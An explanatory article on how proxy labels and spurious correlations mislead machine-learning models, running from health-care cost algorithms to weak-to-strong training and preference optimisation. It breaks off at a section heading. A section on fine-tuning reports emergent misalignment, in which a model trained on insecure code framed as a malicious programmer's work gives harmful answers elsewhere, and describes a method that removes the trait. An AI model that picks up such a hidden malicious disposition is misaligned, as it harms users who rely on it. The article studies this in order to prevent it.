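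When the label is a number, recording error distorts what a model learns if the error goes up or down with an input. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work this out for linear regression. If the true outcome rises by 2 for each unit of an input and the recording error rises by 0.5, the regression learns a slope of 2.5. This increases its mean squared error on the true outcome by a fixed amount that more data does not reduce. If the error is unrelated to the inputs and to the outcome, the regression learns the correct slope of 2.

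### 97% against 93%

Imagine 1,000 cases with two possible labels. A model can recognise 100 of them as a subgroup, and 70 of those 100 have the wrong label, but nothing in the input shows which 70. The other 900 labels are correct.

The table compares three models on a held-out set with the same proportions and kind of errors. The figures are calculated, not measured. The second model has memorised its training data and gives each new case in the subgroup the recorded label of one similar training case.

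| Model | Agreement with recorded labels | Accuracy on the intended target |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong answer throughout the subgroup | 97.0% | 90% |
| Copies the label of a similar training case | 95.8% | 93% |
| Gives the right answer everywhere | 93.0% | 100% |

The model that best fits the labels matches all 900 labels outside the subgroup and the 70 wrong ones inside it. The fully correct model matches the same 900 but only 30 in the subgroup. Accuracy on the held-out set therefore ranks the three models in the reverse order of their true accuracy.

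Scoring the subgroup separately does not help here. The worst model matches 70% of the subgroup's recorded labels and the correct model matches 30%, so a developer who chose by worst-group accuracy would also pick the worst model. Giving the subgroup more weight in training, as group DRO may do, would push the model harder towards the wrong labels.

The average loss can also differ very little between a model that misclassifies the whole subgroup and one that classifies all of it correctly. The lowest average loss that any model can reach on new cases is 0.061, and to reach it, a model must give the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 in the subgroup. A model that leaned very slightly towards the right answer there, and was equally certain elsewhere, would have an average loss of 0.069, only 0.008 higher.

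If the same 70 errors were scattered at random over all 1,000 cases, the correct model would still agree with 93% of the labels. But no other model could be expected to do better on new cases, so the correct model would rank first on the held-out set. The same would be true if the errors stayed in the subgroup but the model had no way to recognise it. A perfect model can therefore score 93% whether or not the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, and a developer can't tell which is the case from the total number of label errors.

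### Spending as a label for medical need

A well-known real case comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Because the programmes are expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used algorithm that predicts a patient's future health-care costs. The health systems treated its output as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

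The bills record spending accurately and become wrong labels only when someone treats spending as a measure of need. They then consistently understate the need of Black patients, because unequal access to care means that less money is spent on them than on equally sick White patients.

At a large academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm produced a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The researchers compared this score with each patient's health in the following year, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

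At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 vs. 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 vs. $7,540 a year).

To see how much this gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated an algorithm without it. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those above the cut-off for automatic identification rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

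An ordinary test would have missed this even with results broken down by race, because the algorithm was accurate for both Black and White patients on the label it had learned, cost. Patients of both races with the same score went on to have similar costs, according to a summary of the study by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth, this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. Most of the problem therefore came from the choice of label.

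A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits on average (4.31 a year versus 4.94) despite being sicker. If this left more of their conditions undiagnosed, the real gap was larger than the measured one.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) define target variable bias as a systematic difference between the outcome people care about and the label that stands in for it. Besides spending as a label for medical need, their examples include re-arrest for reoffending and supervisors' reviews for job performance. Measurement error is only one of several sources they identify. Labels may also cover only a selected set of people, as when a bank sees repayment only for the loans it grants. A decision can also change the label. Enrolling a patient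 in a treatment programme may raise the patient's costs while improving their health, so that spending rises as need falls.

### When leaving out an input helps

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that giving a model more information can do harm when the label is a proxy. Developers usually include all the information they have because they assume a useless input will do no harm.

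They illustrate it with arrests as a label for criminal behaviour. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police catch a larger share of offences there, so if where people live has little effect on how they behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences and is less likely to offend again. But the same person is more likely to be arrested again. Using the neighbourhood therefore makes a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offences.

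Let *y* be the recorded label, *y*\* the intended target, *z* the input in question and *x* all the other inputs. Write $\hat y_{xz}$ for the best prediction of *y* from *x* and *z* together. The algebra in their proof shows that adding *z* changes the mean squared error on the intended target by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat y_{xz}\mid x)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{xz},\,y^*\mid x)\big]$$

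The variance is never negative, so adding *z* cannot help if the covariance is zero or negative. When the prediction is linear in *z*, the model is therefore better without *z* if, among cases with the same *x*, *z* goes up with the recorded label and down with the intended target, or the reverse.

Leaving out *z* helps when its effects on the recorded label and the intended target have opposite signs, but it can also help when the signs match. Suppose one unit of *z* raises the label by 1 and the target by 0.4. A model that uses *z* adds 1, which is 0.6 too much, while a model without *z* adds nothing, which is only 0.4 too little. In the linear case with constant slopes, leaving *z* out helps whenever its effect on the target is less than half its effect on the label. If the label differs from the target only by independent random noise, the two effects are equal, and Zanger-Tishler and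 colleagues prove that adding an input never makes the best prediction worse.

They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health-care data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details such as race, and the other used only the 128 inputs that described current health. They then compared how many of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model found. The model with fewer inputs found more at every programme size they tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

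Leaving out an input reduces the damage but does not correct the label. In a simulation of the arrest example, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that both models' errors still varied systematically with how heavily police patrolled the neighbourhood. The rule is also hard to apply, because a developer can calculate how *z* relates to the recorded label but needs correct labels or an assumption to find out how it relates to the intended target.

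### A fairness check that uses the same label

Many developers check a model for bias by comparing its error rates across groups. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a check can pass for the wrong reason. In its example, a company trains a model to predict employees' performance reviews from their résumés and uses the predictions to score job applicants. It tests the model with standard fairness measures on held-out employees. But the company wants to hire good employees, and research has documented that reviewers often underrate people from some groups.

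The check fails in this invented example. Suppose the held-out set has 100 employees from each of two groups, and 50 in each group are good at their jobs. Reviewers recognise all 50 in group A but only 30 in group B. Judged against the reviews, a model that reproduces them perfectly finds 100% of the well-reviewed employees in both groups and makes no false recommendations. But it finds 100% of the employees who are actually good at their jobs in group A and only 60% in group B.

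Comparing how often the model recommends people from each group would reveal a difference, 50% versus 30%. This comparison, called demographic parity, does not use the labels, and Fawkes and colleagues found it the least sensitive to errors in them. But the difference alone would not show that the reviews were unfair, because the same numbers would appear if group B really had fewer good employees.

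### Inputs that reveal the group

A model can reproduce a group's label errors only if its inputs allow it to recognise the group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested this on seven datasets, including two of medical images. They changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training and validation data but left the test labels unchanged. They then measured how much the share of positive cases the model found differed between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

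They also trained a separate classifier to predict group membership from the other inputs, and scored it by AUC. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives four of their results.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | AUC for identifying the group | Gap with no labels changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
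|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Adult (income), women | 0.935 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| COMPAS (reoffending), African Americans | 0.694 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Folktables (employment), ethnic minorities | 0.682 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

The gap grew most in the datasets whose inputs made the group easiest to infer. These datasets differ in many other ways, but a second experiment also suggests that such inputs contribute to the gap. When the researchers removed the inputs most closely related to gender from the Adult data, the changed labels widened the gap less. Leaving out gender itself is not enough if the remaining inputs reveal it, as Amazon found with its hiring tool.

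A narrow gap between groups can occur when the model gets worse for both. As Ceccon and colleagues changed more labels in Folktables, the model found fewer positive cases in the advantaged group too. It could not easily tell the groups apart, so errors in one group's labels affected its predictions for both.

Wrong labels usually did more harm than missing data. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training set widened the gap by 13 points for women in the Adult data and by at most 5 points in the other comparisons. But on Waterbirds, removing the minority images more than halved worst-group accuracy. This is probably because in the other datasets, a rule learned from one group mostly works for the other, whereas a rule based on the background fails on the Waterbirds minority.

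Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that leaving a group out may be better than including it with slightly biased labels. Their support for this is weak. With 20% of the positive labels changed, the gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was no larger than its standard deviation. The test labels also kept any errors in the original datasets, so the experiments measure only the effect of the errors that the researchers added.

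### What a developer can establish with a proxy label

Developers often have no better label. For example, nobody can directly measure an employee's quality or record every crime. Fawkes and colleagues accept that proxy labels are often unavoidable, and they found bias from proxy labels in 69% of the fairness benchmarks they examined. Spending was a plausible proxy for illness, since sicker patients tend to cost more. Developers can still ask how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion.

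With two classes, correcting one label changes the difference between two models' scores by at most two cases. In the example with 1,000 cases, the worst model leads by 970 to 930, so correcting 20 labels could erase its lead and correcting 21 could reverse it. The lead is certain to hold only if fewer than 2% of the labels are wrong.

Sensitivity analysis extends this idea to other measures. Fawkes and colleagues let the developer set a limit on the probability that the recorded label differs from the intended one. Their software searches all the causal models that fit the data and the developer's assumptions, and reports the lowest and highest values the fairness measure could have. They tested one classifier that had been trained on the Adult data to have equal error rates across groups, allowing up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing from the data.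 Under these assumptions, the upper limit on the difference in error rates was the largest value possible. This worst case does not show that the classifier was unfair, but it does show that the original check could not establish that it was fair.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. For predictions of reoffending, a developer might assume that everyone with a recorded new offence really committed it, so the only label errors are unrecorded offences. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can give a false sense of security, and they recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

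Zanger-Tishler and colleagues varied the assumptions in another way. They took real records of 25,918 felony arrests and simulated who would go on to offend, using a range of assumed links between neighbourhood and behaviour. Including the neighbourhood made predictions of offending worse when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people. It made predictions better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. A developer can use the simulation to see which fact about the world determines whether to include the neighbourhood, but not to establish which assumption is true.

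Outside information can sometimes supply that fact. Mikhaeil and colleagues consider models that predict diabetes from survey data, with a doctor's diagnosis as the label. Published estimates suggest that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with diabetes. If these rates held at every level of risk, a person with a true risk of 20% would appear to have a risk of 14.2% without insurance and 16.8% with it. An uninsured person could then miss a screening test that an insured person with the same true risk received.

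Mikhaeil and colleagues built a model of how people get diagnosed, in which uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor identifies the disease. They used the published estimates to decide how much more severe. The survey had also measured blood sugar, so they could compare the model's predictions with actual disease. The predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the correct labels and were better than those of ordinary regression, with or without insurance status as an input. They could not have worked out the size of the correction from the diagnoses alone. When outside estimates are weak, they advise varying the correction to see how much the predictions change.

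A small sample of better labels provides more direct evidence. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that a sample too small for training can still show which inputs improve predictions of the intended target. In the example with 1,000 cases, a developer who carefully relabelled 200 random cases would expect to find about 14 errors, all among the 20 or so cases from the subgroup. Seeing the errors concentrated there, the developer would not mistake them for harmless noise, as they might if they saw only the overall error rate of 7%.

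If the developer is choosing between the best fit and the correct model, they can relabel fewer cases by picking ones on which the two disagree, all of which are in the subgroup. Ten would probably be enough. The correct model would be right on all ten, and if the two models were equally likely to be right on each case, the chance of one of them getting all ten right would be only about one in 500. This works only if at least one of the models gets the subgroup right, and two models trained on the same labels may well make the same mistake. Relabelling random cases avoids that problem but requires a larger sample when the subgroup is rare. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, 200 random cases would include only about two from it.

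## Language models trained on labels and preferences that carry a proxy

Relabelling by hand is slow, so developers of language models often have another model write the labels, or ask people only which of two answers they prefer. Either method can carry a proxy, because a labelling model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar cases, and the answers people prefer may also tend to be longer or more flattering. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small language models. The strongest language models in these studies are GPT-4, from 2023, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does in the leading systems of 2026.

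### Learning from a weaker model

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model (the teacher) labels examples, and a stronger pretrained model (the student) trains on these pseudo-labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained models from the GPT-4 family and measured the performance gap recovered:

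$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

All three terms are accuracies measured against correct labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of it.

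The students also learned the teachers' errors. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had seen each example at most once, so it could not have been memorising repeated examples. It was learning to predict the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the pseudo-labels perfectly would copy its teacher and recover none of the gap.

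Stopping early helped mainly when Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point using correct labels. On the language tasks, this recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than choosing the stopping point with the teacher's labels. They call using the correct labels this way cheating, because a developer who had them could have trained on them.

Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the teacher's errors. According to OpenAI's web summary of the research, *Weak to strong generalization*, the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

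*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and likewise advises against training too long on weak labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), which tests language models on mathematics, warns that filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Its two-stage method therefore improves both the labels and the questions.

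### When teacher and student see different mixes

The teacher may have learned a proxy from its training data, and the examples it labels for the student may contain a different share of exceptions to that proxy. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study how these two shares interact. They write $\eta_\ell$ for the share of these exceptions (the minority) in the teacher's labelled data, $\eta_u$ for their share in the unlabelled data that it labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ for their share in the test data.

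Their theory concerns regression. Teacher and student could both learn the correct rule from unlimited correct data, but the teacher has only a limited number of noisy labels. The teacher's internal features mix the core information with information about the group, while the student's features separate the two better. In the simplest case, the two models represent the group in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited pseudo-labels. Their errors are then proportional to

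$$\text{teacher: } p+m(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\qquad\text{student: } 1+m(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$$

Here *p* is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation of the group, and *m* measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The student does better on the first term because it needs fewer features. The second term arises because a regression is most precise near the average of its training data. If the student's data has the same mix as the teacher's, errors that depend on the group tend to cancel. As the mixes diverge, the student's error grows with the squared difference between them, and its advantage over the teacher shrinks.

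In this theory, the advantage can vanish no matter how many pseudo-labels the student receives. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The teacher's second term is then 0.01*m* and the student's is 0.09*m*, so the student does worse than the teacher whenever *m* exceeds 12.5(*p* − 1).

This example depends on a simplification. The error on a mixed test set is the weighted average of the errors on its groups. The formula gives the teacher a second term of 0.16*m* on the majority and 0.36*m* on the minority, so a balanced test should give 0.26*m* instead of 0.01*m*. The student would still do better than the teacher. The formula fits a single population whose average shifts with the minority's share, and simulations with Gaussian data matched it. For data made up of distinct groups, the image experiments are better evidence.

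Liu and colleagues formed ten teacher–student pairs from five pretrained vision models, training only a final classifier on each model and keeping the rest fixed. Besides Waterbirds, they used faces whose age correlated with gender (BFFHQ), cats and dogs whose species correlated with an indoor or outdoor scene (BG-COCO), and objects whose type correlated with the background (ImageNet-9). They varied the minority group's share of the student's data but kept the teacher's data the same. The table gives the number of pairs, out of ten, that moved in the direction the theory predicts.

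| Dataset | Balanced teacher: student's gain rose with more minority images (average / worst group) | Skewed teacher: student's gain fell with more minority images (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 / 10 | 7 / 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 / 9 | 8 / 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 / 10 | 8 / 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 / not defined | 9 / not defined |

The results for skewed teachers are surprising because balancing the data usually helps the minority. When the teacher supplies the labels, however, balancing can add systematic label error. If a teacher is right on 95% of majority images and 60% of minority images, 6.75% of the pseudo-labels are wrong when 5% of the student's images come from the minority, and 22.5% are wrong when half do. In the balanced dataset, most of the errors fall on the minority.

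The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose needs no group labels in training. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on their pseudo-labels with a different loss:

$$\ell_q=\frac{1-q_{\text{label}}^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $q_{\text{label}}$ is the probability the student gives to the pseudo-label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss cannot exceed 1/*q*, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a wrong pseudo-label has less influence when the student gives it a low probability. With *q* = 0.7 and a probability of 0.01, the loss is 1.37, compared with 4.6 for cross-entropy.

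Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Worst-group accuracy improved by a mean of 21.1% on Waterbirds, 3.8% on BFFHQ and 7.7% on BG-COCO, also in relative terms. The three comparisons in which average accuracy did not improve all used a skewed teacher and balanced data for the student.

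With skewed teachers, choosing confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the images instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, and going back to cross-entropy loss lowered it by 2.4. The confident subset had a smaller share of minority images, so the method worked partly by removing the images that the teacher was most likely to mislabel. A developer with correct labels would want to keep those images.

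### Three ways to fine-tune a language model

Developers can also fine-tune language models on example answers or on judgements of answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers word by word. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score highly without moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.

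*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted spurious features in tasks that involved mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions from documents. They set the strength of the correlation at 10% or 90% and trained 162 models.

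Accuracy often fell at the higher setting, but in some conditions it held steady or even rose. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context. The theory of learning speed suggests that accuracy may not have fallen in some conditions because the model already performed the task well enough that the planted cue hardly lowered its loss.

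### How irrelevant features enter preferences

People compare whole answers, whose features tend to go together. For example, a more thorough answer is usually longer. Kobalczyk (2025) notes that these correlations make it hard for a reward model to generalise to cases where they no longer hold, and that developers often collect comparisons opportunistically from users.

As *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) explains, DPO is a form of supervised learning, so its training loss behaves much like a classifier's. The loss on one pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin *m* measures how much training has increased the model's tendency to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.

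Suppose a model's margin is a weighted sum of two differences between the preferred and the rejected answer, one in quality and one in length. The quality difference is 2 in half the pairs and 0.4 in the other half. The length difference is +1 if the preferred answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The better answer is always preferred, so no label is wrong, and it is also the longer one in 80% of the pairs in each half.

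If both weights start at zero and gradient descent takes small steps, the length weight is 0.70 when the quality weight reaches 1.5. The table shows the margins at that point. These figures and those in the last column are calculated, not measured.

| Preferred answer | Share of pairs | Margin | Loss | Margin after training with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better, longer | 40% | 3.70 | 0.02 | 3.49 |
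| Much better, shorter | 10% | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.51 |
| Slightly better, longer | 40% | 1.30 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Slightly better, shorter | 10% | −0.10 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.19, and the model ranks 90% of the pairs correctly. But it misranks every close pair in which the better answer is shorter. If the better answer were shorter 80% of the time, the same model would rank only 60% of the pairs correctly. Further training would correct this simple model's error once the loss fell to about 0.14, but developers usually keep a preference-trained model close to its starting point.

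*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya et al., 2026) proves a more general result for models that score answers by a weighted sum of features. It assumes that training changes the weights only moderately, that no irrelevant feature tracks quality perfectly, and that no comparison favours the worse answer. Under these assumptions, training by DPO or RLHF gives irrelevant features some weight even with unlimited data.

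Preference training can give weight to an irrelevant feature in two ways. First, if the feature's average difference between preferred and rejected answers, $\mu_s$, is not zero, the feature predicts the winner, and its weight changes from the first step. Second, the feature can gain weight because its differences correlate with differences in quality. This can happen even when $\mu_s$ is zero, for instance if long answers win the clear comparisons and short ones win the close comparisons. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that both effects depend only on the distribution of comparisons, so more data from the same source does not remove them.

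### Adding tied pairs

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features, and choosing the winner of each at random. The expected loss on a tie is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-m})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{m})$$

This loss is lowest when *m* is zero. The two answers have the same quality, so the quality weight does not affect *m*. The model can therefore lower the loss only by giving less weight to the irrelevant differences. Under a further stability assumption, Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce the weight on irrelevant features, and that a larger share of ties reduces it more. The training set still needs ordinary comparisons, because ties give no information about which answers are better.

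In the example above, suppose ties differing by one unit of length make up 30% of the training pairs. When the quality weight reaches 1.5, the length weight is then 0.49 instead of 0.70, and the model ranks all four kinds of pair correctly.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network and on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter language model. When they reversed the correlation at test time, the small network trained without ties scored about 25%, whether trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, it reached about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs.

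The language model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice. In training, irrelevant details such as street number, building age and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with the better choice.

| DPO training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
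| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

A test set with the same correlation as the training data would not have distinguished the three models. The models trained with ties also saw more data, but those in the last two rows saw the same amount, so the 10-point difference between them when the correlation is reversed must come from the kind of tie. The experiment is synthetic and the model is very small, so the result is weak evidence of how well ties would work in a large preference dataset with many overlapping cues.

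The ties did not have to be exact, but a consistent error in judging them would matter. Ties remove a correlation between quality and an irrelevant feature without correcting a bias in the judgement of quality. If the judge overrates long answers, two answers that seem equally good to it will often be a longer, slightly worse one and a shorter, slightly better one. Training the model to be indifferent between them would teach it the judge's preference for length.

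*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses a related method to teach models facts without teaching them the style of the preferred answers. For pairs that differ only in style, it always marks the answer in the opposite style as the winner, and it weights these pairs so that the average style difference is zero at the start of training. The developer has to know which style to reverse, whereas random labels can also reduce the weight on features nobody has identified, provided the ties differ in them. The researchers have not compared the two methods directly.

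### Traits that come with the choice of data

A few pairs in the hotel data broke the correlation, but when a developer selects fine-tuning examples in the same way, all of the examples may share a trait. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

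In the best-known case, researchers created training examples by prompting another model to write code with hidden security flaws, as if it were a malicious programmer hiding their intentions. A model can therefore lower its training loss on each example by learning to write insecure code or by learning to write like someone malicious. A model fine-tuned on this code also gave misaligned answers about ethics and personal matters. When the researchers presented the same kind of code as educational material, the wider misalignment did not appear, so the difference came from the framing of the examples rather than the flaws in the code.

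Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to remove such a trait without knowing in advance what it is. They assume that the trait pushes the model's weights in nearly the same direction on every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. They first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and find the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, written $uv^\top$, where *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1. Then they discard the fine-tuned model and start again, removing that pattern from every gradient *g*:

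$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

The model can still use what it had already learned about the trait, but fine-tuning cannot easily make it rely on the trait more. The method, called GRASP, works in theory only if the trait produces a much stronger consistent gradient than the task does.

They tested it on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. For the chat model they used two datasets, one of subtly wrong medical advice and one of financial advice from Reddit. They had deliberately made 70% of the Reddit posts right-leaning and the rest neutral.

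| Fine-tuning data and measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers elsewhere | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: vulnerable code written | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice: misaligned answers elsewhere | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice: adherence to the training style (0–5) | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit: right-leaning answers on other political topics | 33.6% | 47.3% | 39.7% |
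| Reddit: substance of financial advice (0–5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The misalignment figures for both datasets exclude incoherent answers. With those answers included, the misaligned share for the insecure-code dataset is 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and GRASP still reduces it to zero. Writing vulnerable code counts as success here because it was the narrow task in the training data. The general test used only eight questions, each asked 100 times, so a result of zero does not show that the trait had disappeared in every situation.

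In the Reddit experiment, GRASP more than halved the political drift and produced more substantive financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning. But by GPT-4o's grading, the original model's advice was better than either, so fine-tuning had made the model worse at the task it was meant to teach.

Longer training could also bring a trait back. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested a variant of the method that identified the trait from labelled examples of misaligned answers. When they trained a model this way on the insecure code, 0.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned after one epoch and 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had learned another way to encode the trait. With GRASP, the rate stayed at zero through three epochs.

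### Two features that always match

When two features match in every training example, as shape and location did in the pictures of stars and moons, a simple experiment shows which one the model has learned. The researcher fine-tunes the model on passages that are either Spanish code, labelled X, or English prose, labelled Y, then tests it on Spanish prose and English code. A model that has learned to recognise code will label only the English code X, and one that has learned to recognise Spanish will label only the Spanish prose X.

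An exploratory project applied this test to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using 663 pairs of 37 features. In the example above, the model followed the language. Its choices were consistent enough for the researcher to give each feature a strength, like a chess rating, and use the difference in strength to predict which feature the model would follow in a new pair. These predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs.

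Features visible throughout a passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. For instance, when the false training passages were emotional in tone and the truthful ones flat, the model learned tone and grouped flat passages with the truthful ones even when every sentence was false. A developer who trained a lie detector on such data could get perfect training accuracy from a detector of emotional language.

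Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it. In a larger model (27 billion parameters), harmful advice competed better with other features, and naming the intended feature worked even for lying. Adding counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. In the linear model with two inputs, by contrast, the minority's share determined how fast each weight grew.

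The researcher also tried adding a whole third combination, such as English code, labelled according to the intended feature. The model then classified the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours paired with a much stronger feature. AI agents wrote most of the code for this project, and the researcher thinks at least one of the project's conclusions is probably wrong. The broad ranking of features is more secure because much the same order appeared in several other models and under DPO.

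## Which held-out tests show the gap

Testing a fine-tuned model on English code and Spanish prose showed which feature it had learned, because neither combination appeared in its training data. A random held-out sample from the training source would have contained only Spanish code and English prose, and a model that followed either feature could have scored 100%. A held-out test can show that a model relies on a proxy only if it meets four conditions:

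- It contains cases where the proxy and the intended target disagree.
- It scores those cases separately, or gives them enough weight in the overall score.
- Their labels record the intended target and do not come from the proxy.
- There are enough of them for the score to be reliable.

### When the source contains no exceptions

If a share λ of a source's cases are exceptions to the proxy, a random test set of *n* cases from that source contains none of them with probability $(1-\lambda)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one exception, a developer needs about 3/λ cases, which is 60 if λ is 5% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

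If λ is zero, a model that follows the proxy and a model that follows the intended target give the same answer on every case from that source, so they get the same score on every sample. Collecting more data from that source or splitting it differently won't help. Cases on which the two models differ have to come from another source, or someone has to make them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish cases where a proxy improves predictions on the source data from cases where a model can predict equally well without it. As an example of the first, they cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions partly from the surgical ink around those that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph does not contain, so a network that ignored the ink could score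 lower on an ordinary held-out set, even though it is the better model. But a clear photograph of a bird contains everything needed to identify it, so a model that ignores the background can score as well on such a set as one that uses it.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out score. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

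### Equal scores, different models

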